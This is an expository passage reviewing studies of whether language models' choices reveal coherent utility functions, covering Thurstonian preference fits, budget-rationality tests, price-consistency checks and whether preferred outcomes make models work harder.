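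Work on still newer models points in the same direction, although it measures other things. *In LLM Reasoning There Is Irrationality on Top of Value Misalignment* measures how far models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4, fall short of maximising expected utility on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Longer reasoning reduced the shortfall, but each extension helped less than the one before. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* compared people and models on tasks that required gathering evidence before deciding. Extended reasoning greatly improved the conclusions models drew from the evidence, but only modestly improved their choice of which evidence to collect.

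## Whether large models' choices reveal a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in *Utility Engineering* that language models' choices become more consistent as the models grow, even when the models answer with a single letter. The researchers conclude that large models have coherent value systems that nobody designed and that a utility function can describe.

### One scale for 500 outcomes

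The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes. In one the model receives a kayak, in another global poverty falls by 10%, and in a third an asteroid devastates the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, and allowed only A or B as an answer. They typically asked each question ten times at temperature 1, presented every pair in both orders, and pooled the answers. The 23 models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and many smaller open-weight models.

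They then fitted a Thurstonian model, named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It gives each outcome o a utility that varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ_o and variance σ_o². The utilities of two outcomes vary independently, so their difference is also normal, and

$$P(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi\big((\mu_x-\mu_y)/s\big),\qquad s^2=\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2$$

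Here s is the standard deviation of the difference, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If a car has a mean utility of 1 and a kayak 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks the car 84% of the time. With variances of 2, it picks the car 69% of the time. This is a random utility model like the softmax, but the noise is normal instead of Gumbel, and each outcome has its own variance.

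A set of 500 outcomes has 124,750 possible pairs, so Mazeika and colleagues asked about only some of them. They started with a random selection, then added pairs of outcomes with similar estimated utilities and few earlier comparisons.

Larger models chose more decisively between two outcomes, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness. The probability of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes also fell with size, to below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% when choices are made by coin toss. For larger models, the fitted utilities also predicted more accurately which outcome the model would usually pick in comparisons that the researchers had left out of the fit.

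To test whether models' choices fit expected utility, the researchers added lotteries to the options and estimated each lottery's utility directly. If the choices fit, a lottery's utility should equal the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If receiving nothing has a utility of 0 and receiving $100 has a utility of 2, an even chance of either should have a utility of 1. An estimate of 0.7 would leave a gap of 0.3. The average gap shrank as models became more capable. It also shrank for uncertain events without stated probabilities. For example, the researchers compared the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election with the utilities of individual candidates winning.

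But a small gap is weak evidence for the independence axiom. With the probability weights from the previous section (α at 0.65 and β at 1), an agent treats a 50% chance as about 45%. Its gap on the $100 lottery would be only 0.09, even though the same weights produce the common-ratio effect. A large gap would not prove a violation either, because the two utility scales involved need not match. The Thurstonian scale comes from how much the answers vary, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's comes from choices between lotteries.

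The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

### What a good fit shows

A good fit doesn't show that the answers come from a single agent. The Thurstonian model gives each outcome a normal distribution of utilities, and drawing one utility from each distribution produces a complete ranking. It is therefore a mixture of rankings, and can describe a crowd of people who each have a fixed ranking just as well as one agent whose tastes vary.

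A text predictor will therefore pass these tests if the authors it predicts mostly agree. Suppose that 90% of authors rank a fall in poverty above a kayak and a kayak above an asteroid impact, and the rest are spread evenly over the other five rankings. An exact predictor then picks the more popular option in each of the three pairs 94% of the time. Its majority choices contain no cycle, unlike those in the holiday example, and one set of utilities predicts all of them.

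The study also found that larger models had more similar utilities, even across model families, which fits this explanation. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. Models should converge as they get better at predicting the same text. But most of the experiments used chat models, so similar post-training could also have made their utilities alike.

The study also found that a linear formula could estimate an outcome's utility from a model's internal vectors. In the largest models, this formula predicted choices almost as well as the Thurstonian fit. This is evidence that the network represents how desirable an outcome is. Predicting human text also requires such a representation, because it involves predicting what people will prefer.

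Pooling the answers from the two orders before fitting removes part of the inconsistency. As in the Llama gambles, a model that answers A in both orders then counts as choosing each outcome half the time. The Thurstonian model can fit this by giving the two outcomes equal means. Pooling improved the fit considerably for a wide range of models.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is justified because some models express indifference by always answering A when they have to choose. In their example, GPT-4o chose between a car and a sum of money, with the options presented in both orders. It took the money both times when the sum was $10,000, and the car both times when the sum was $1,000. When the sum was $3,000, it answered A both times.

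The example rules out a model that ignores the options, but not one with a position bias that matters only between close options. It also doesn't distinguish indifference from a gap in the model's preferences. A model that values money and is indifferent between $3,000 and the car should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. If GPT-4o still answered A both times, it would be treating both $3,000 and $3,100 as equally good as the car while presumably preferring $3,100 to $3,000, which no utility function allows.

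Studies that looked for this kind of inconsistency found more of it. Wasson and colleagues, who kept results from the two orders separate, often found that no single ranking fit a model's moral choices, and Chawla and colleagues often needed several rankings to describe one model. Other changes to the prompt seem to matter less. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated across seven languages, different option labels, and prompts that placed the question after software engineering material.

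Even a stable fit can make a mild preference look extreme. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They calculated such exchange rates by fitting a curve to the utility of saving N people from each country:

$$U(N)=a\ln N+b$$

If two countries have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). If a is 0.2 and the utilities for equal numbers of lives differ by 0.46, the exchange rate is 10 to 1. Yet with variances of 0.5, the model would favour the first country only 68% of the time when the numbers are equal. When the curve is flat, the model responds weakly to the number of lives, and dividing by the small slope turns a small difference in utility into a large difference in the value of each life.

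### Earlier tests with budgets

Before this work, economists had looked for utility functions in how models spend a budget. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between two goods at 25 sets of prices. Depending on the task, the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for the chooser and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The table gives the average of Afriat's efficiency index, which is 1 when a utility function explains all the choices.

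| | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices stated the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 listed options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

The condition was hard to meet by chance, since 99.9% of simulated agents that chose at random violated it. But the first result depended on the wording. The original prompt gave the number of units one point would buy, and the alternative gave the number of points needed to buy one unit. The budgets were the same, yet with the alternative wording GPT-3.5 almost stopped responding to prices in the questions about risk and time. People's scores fell less than GPT-3.5's did.

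Chen and colleagues suggest that common phrases such as "50-50 split" may have led the model to choose near the middle of the range. This can't fully explain its score of 0.698, because an agent that always splits its points equally gets a perfect score, as does one that always buys equal amounts of both goods. An agent can therefore pass the test by following a simple habit.

In *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, Seror (2024) adapted the method to five moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to withhold the truth to spare someone's feelings. In each of 161 rounds, a model picked one of 100 combinations of answers to the five questions. A constraint similar to a budget limited the available combinations, so agreeing more with one statement could require agreeing less with another.

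Such restricted menus can force even a consistent agent into contradictions. Seror therefore compared each model's score with those of random choices from the same menus. Seven of the 39 models did better than 95% of the random sets, when about two would be expected to by chance. One of the seven was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so consistency did not simply rise with size. The seven models' estimated ideal answers were all close to the middle of the scale, so a habit of giving moderate answers could explain much of their consistency. Seror also warns that the consistency may come from imitating moral discourse.

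Later models have done well in the standard budget test. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports average scores of 0.953 to 1.000 for choices about risk and 0.968 to 0.999 for choices about sharing, at or above the upper part of the human ranges. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that such results still depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the type of choice. Buchanan and Foster found that choices between portfolios were highly transitive but still shifted with economically irrelevant details.

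### Prices that do not add up

A single utility function should also account for answers to different kinds of question. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this for software that makes choices on a person's behalf. Such software can describe the person's tastes to a language model and ask how much that person would pay for something.

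In one question, the researchers name an item and ask for the highest price the person would pay. In the other, they describe two offers with prices and ask how much to add to the second price to make the person indifferent between the offers. They link the two questions by assuming that an offer's utility is the item's value in dollars minus its price.

For example, suppose a model answers that someone would pay up to $400 for one flight and $500 for another, and the tickets cost $220 and $360. The first flight is worth $180 more than its price, and the second $140 more. In the direct comparison, the model should answer −$40, meaning the second ticket would have to be $40 cheaper to match the first. If it answers +$30, it favours the first flight when valuing them separately and the second when comparing them directly.

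Direct comparisons must also agree with each other. Suppose the model answers that the person would be indifferent between A and B if B cost $20 more, between B and C if C cost $30 more, and between A and C if C cost $10 more. All three answers fit a ranking of C above B and B above A, but the first two imply that C is worth $50 more than A. If the person traded at these values, a dealer could charge $20 to swap A for B and $30 to swap B for C, then pay $10 to swap C back for A, making $40 on each round. A transitive ranking of the three offers doesn't prevent this, because the cycle appears only when the offers are combined with payments.

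Ford and colleagues asked six models about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, using three descriptions of a person's tastes for each type of item. Each model got 300 questions and was asked each one 15 times, always in a separate conversation. For each description, they found the values that best fitted all the average answers, without restricting how an item's features determine its value.

No model was consistent overall. Five failed the test for all nine descriptions, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four. The table gives the error that remained after fitting the best values, as a percentage of the average price. The last three columns show how often answers conflicted by more than sampling error would explain.

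| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Comparisons did not add up | The two question types disagreed | The two question types favoured opposite offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 69% | 85% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53% | 77% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 39% | 83% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 40% | 65% | 4.2% |
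| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55% | 88% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6% | 42% | 2.1% |

The models' rankings were much more consistent than their amounts. Adding up comparisons reversed a preference in at most 4.2% of cases for any model, and never for three of them. Conflicts between the two types of question were more serious. Claude Opus 4.8's answers to the two types favored opposite offers in 6 of 48 cases, so a shopping agent's purchase would have depended on which type its developer had chosen.

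Qwen had the largest error on hotels, so its low failure rates don't show that it was the most consistent model. Its answers probably varied more from one call to the next, which makes a conflict harder to confirm statistically. The researchers warn against comparing the three kinds of purchase because the hotel questions had a different structure.

Some of the conflicts may come from the assumption that utility is value minus price. For someone on a tight budget, an extra $100 in rent hurts more at $2,200 a month than at $1,400, so the two questions could reasonably give different results. The models were also estimating another person's preferences, and the prices people state depend on how they are asked. Ford and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their study doesn't show whether the models are less consistent than the people they stand in for. Mazeika and colleagues'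 fit could not have revealed these conflicts, because it used only one type of question.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

If a model's ranking of outcomes reflects its goals, it should work harder when a preferred outcome is at stake. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first estimated Thurstonian utilities for four kinds of outcome: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. The preferences were highly coherent by this measure, since the utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and kind of outcome.

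The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The researchers presented each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They wrote the prompts in pairs that differed only in the outcome, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged which text in each pair was better without seeing the promised outcomes.

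Across 8,400 pairs, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. Zhou and Ackerman ran three other comparisons on the same tasks to check that the method could detect a difference in quality.

| Comparison | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make an effort or no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
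| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Telling the models to make an effort had a clear effect in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the preferred outcome had no clear effect in any of them. For example, reports on technical failures were 66 words longer on average with the effort instruction, but less than 2 words longer with the preferred outcome.

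Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires that motivate the models. A text predictor could produce both parts of this result without wanting anything. It can answer a survey about outcomes as a typical author or the Assistant would, and it can write better when the prompt describes a world-class writer, because such writers produce better text.

Larger differences in utility did not produce larger effects. Even a promise to save 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated outcome, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help. These results count against one possible defense of real preferences, that the incentive was too weak because the prize was only a sentence in a prompt and the model may have treated the competition as fictional. The interval still allows for a small effect, up to 3.6 percentage points above an even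 split, or about an eighth of the effect of the effort instruction.

Another weakness of the comparison is that it can detect a preference only if a model tries harder for the outcome it prefers. A model that loses nothing by trying hard should do its best for any outcome it considers better than nothing, including a low-ranked one such as saving a smaller number of people. Its two texts would then be equally good even if it had strong preferences. The models weren't already doing their best, however, since they wrote better texts when given the effort instruction. Texts written for preferred outcomes were also no better than texts from the ordinary prompt used in the effort comparison, winning 48.6% of the time.

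Post-training may have separated preferences from effort. Developers reward good answers regardless of what a prompt promises, so training does little to make a model write better for a cause it prefers. But developers do train models not to help with harmful requests, which could explain why harmful outcomes made the writing worse. Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained against them, and removed outright refusals before the comparison. If so, a model's ranking could still guide its choices between actions even though it doesn't affect how well the model writes.

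According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. A more direct test would give a model a fixed amount of work to divide between several writing competitions. If it consistently put more work into those whose prizes it ranked higher, the ranking would predict not only survey answers but also how the model divides its work, although the quality of each text might still not depend on the prize.
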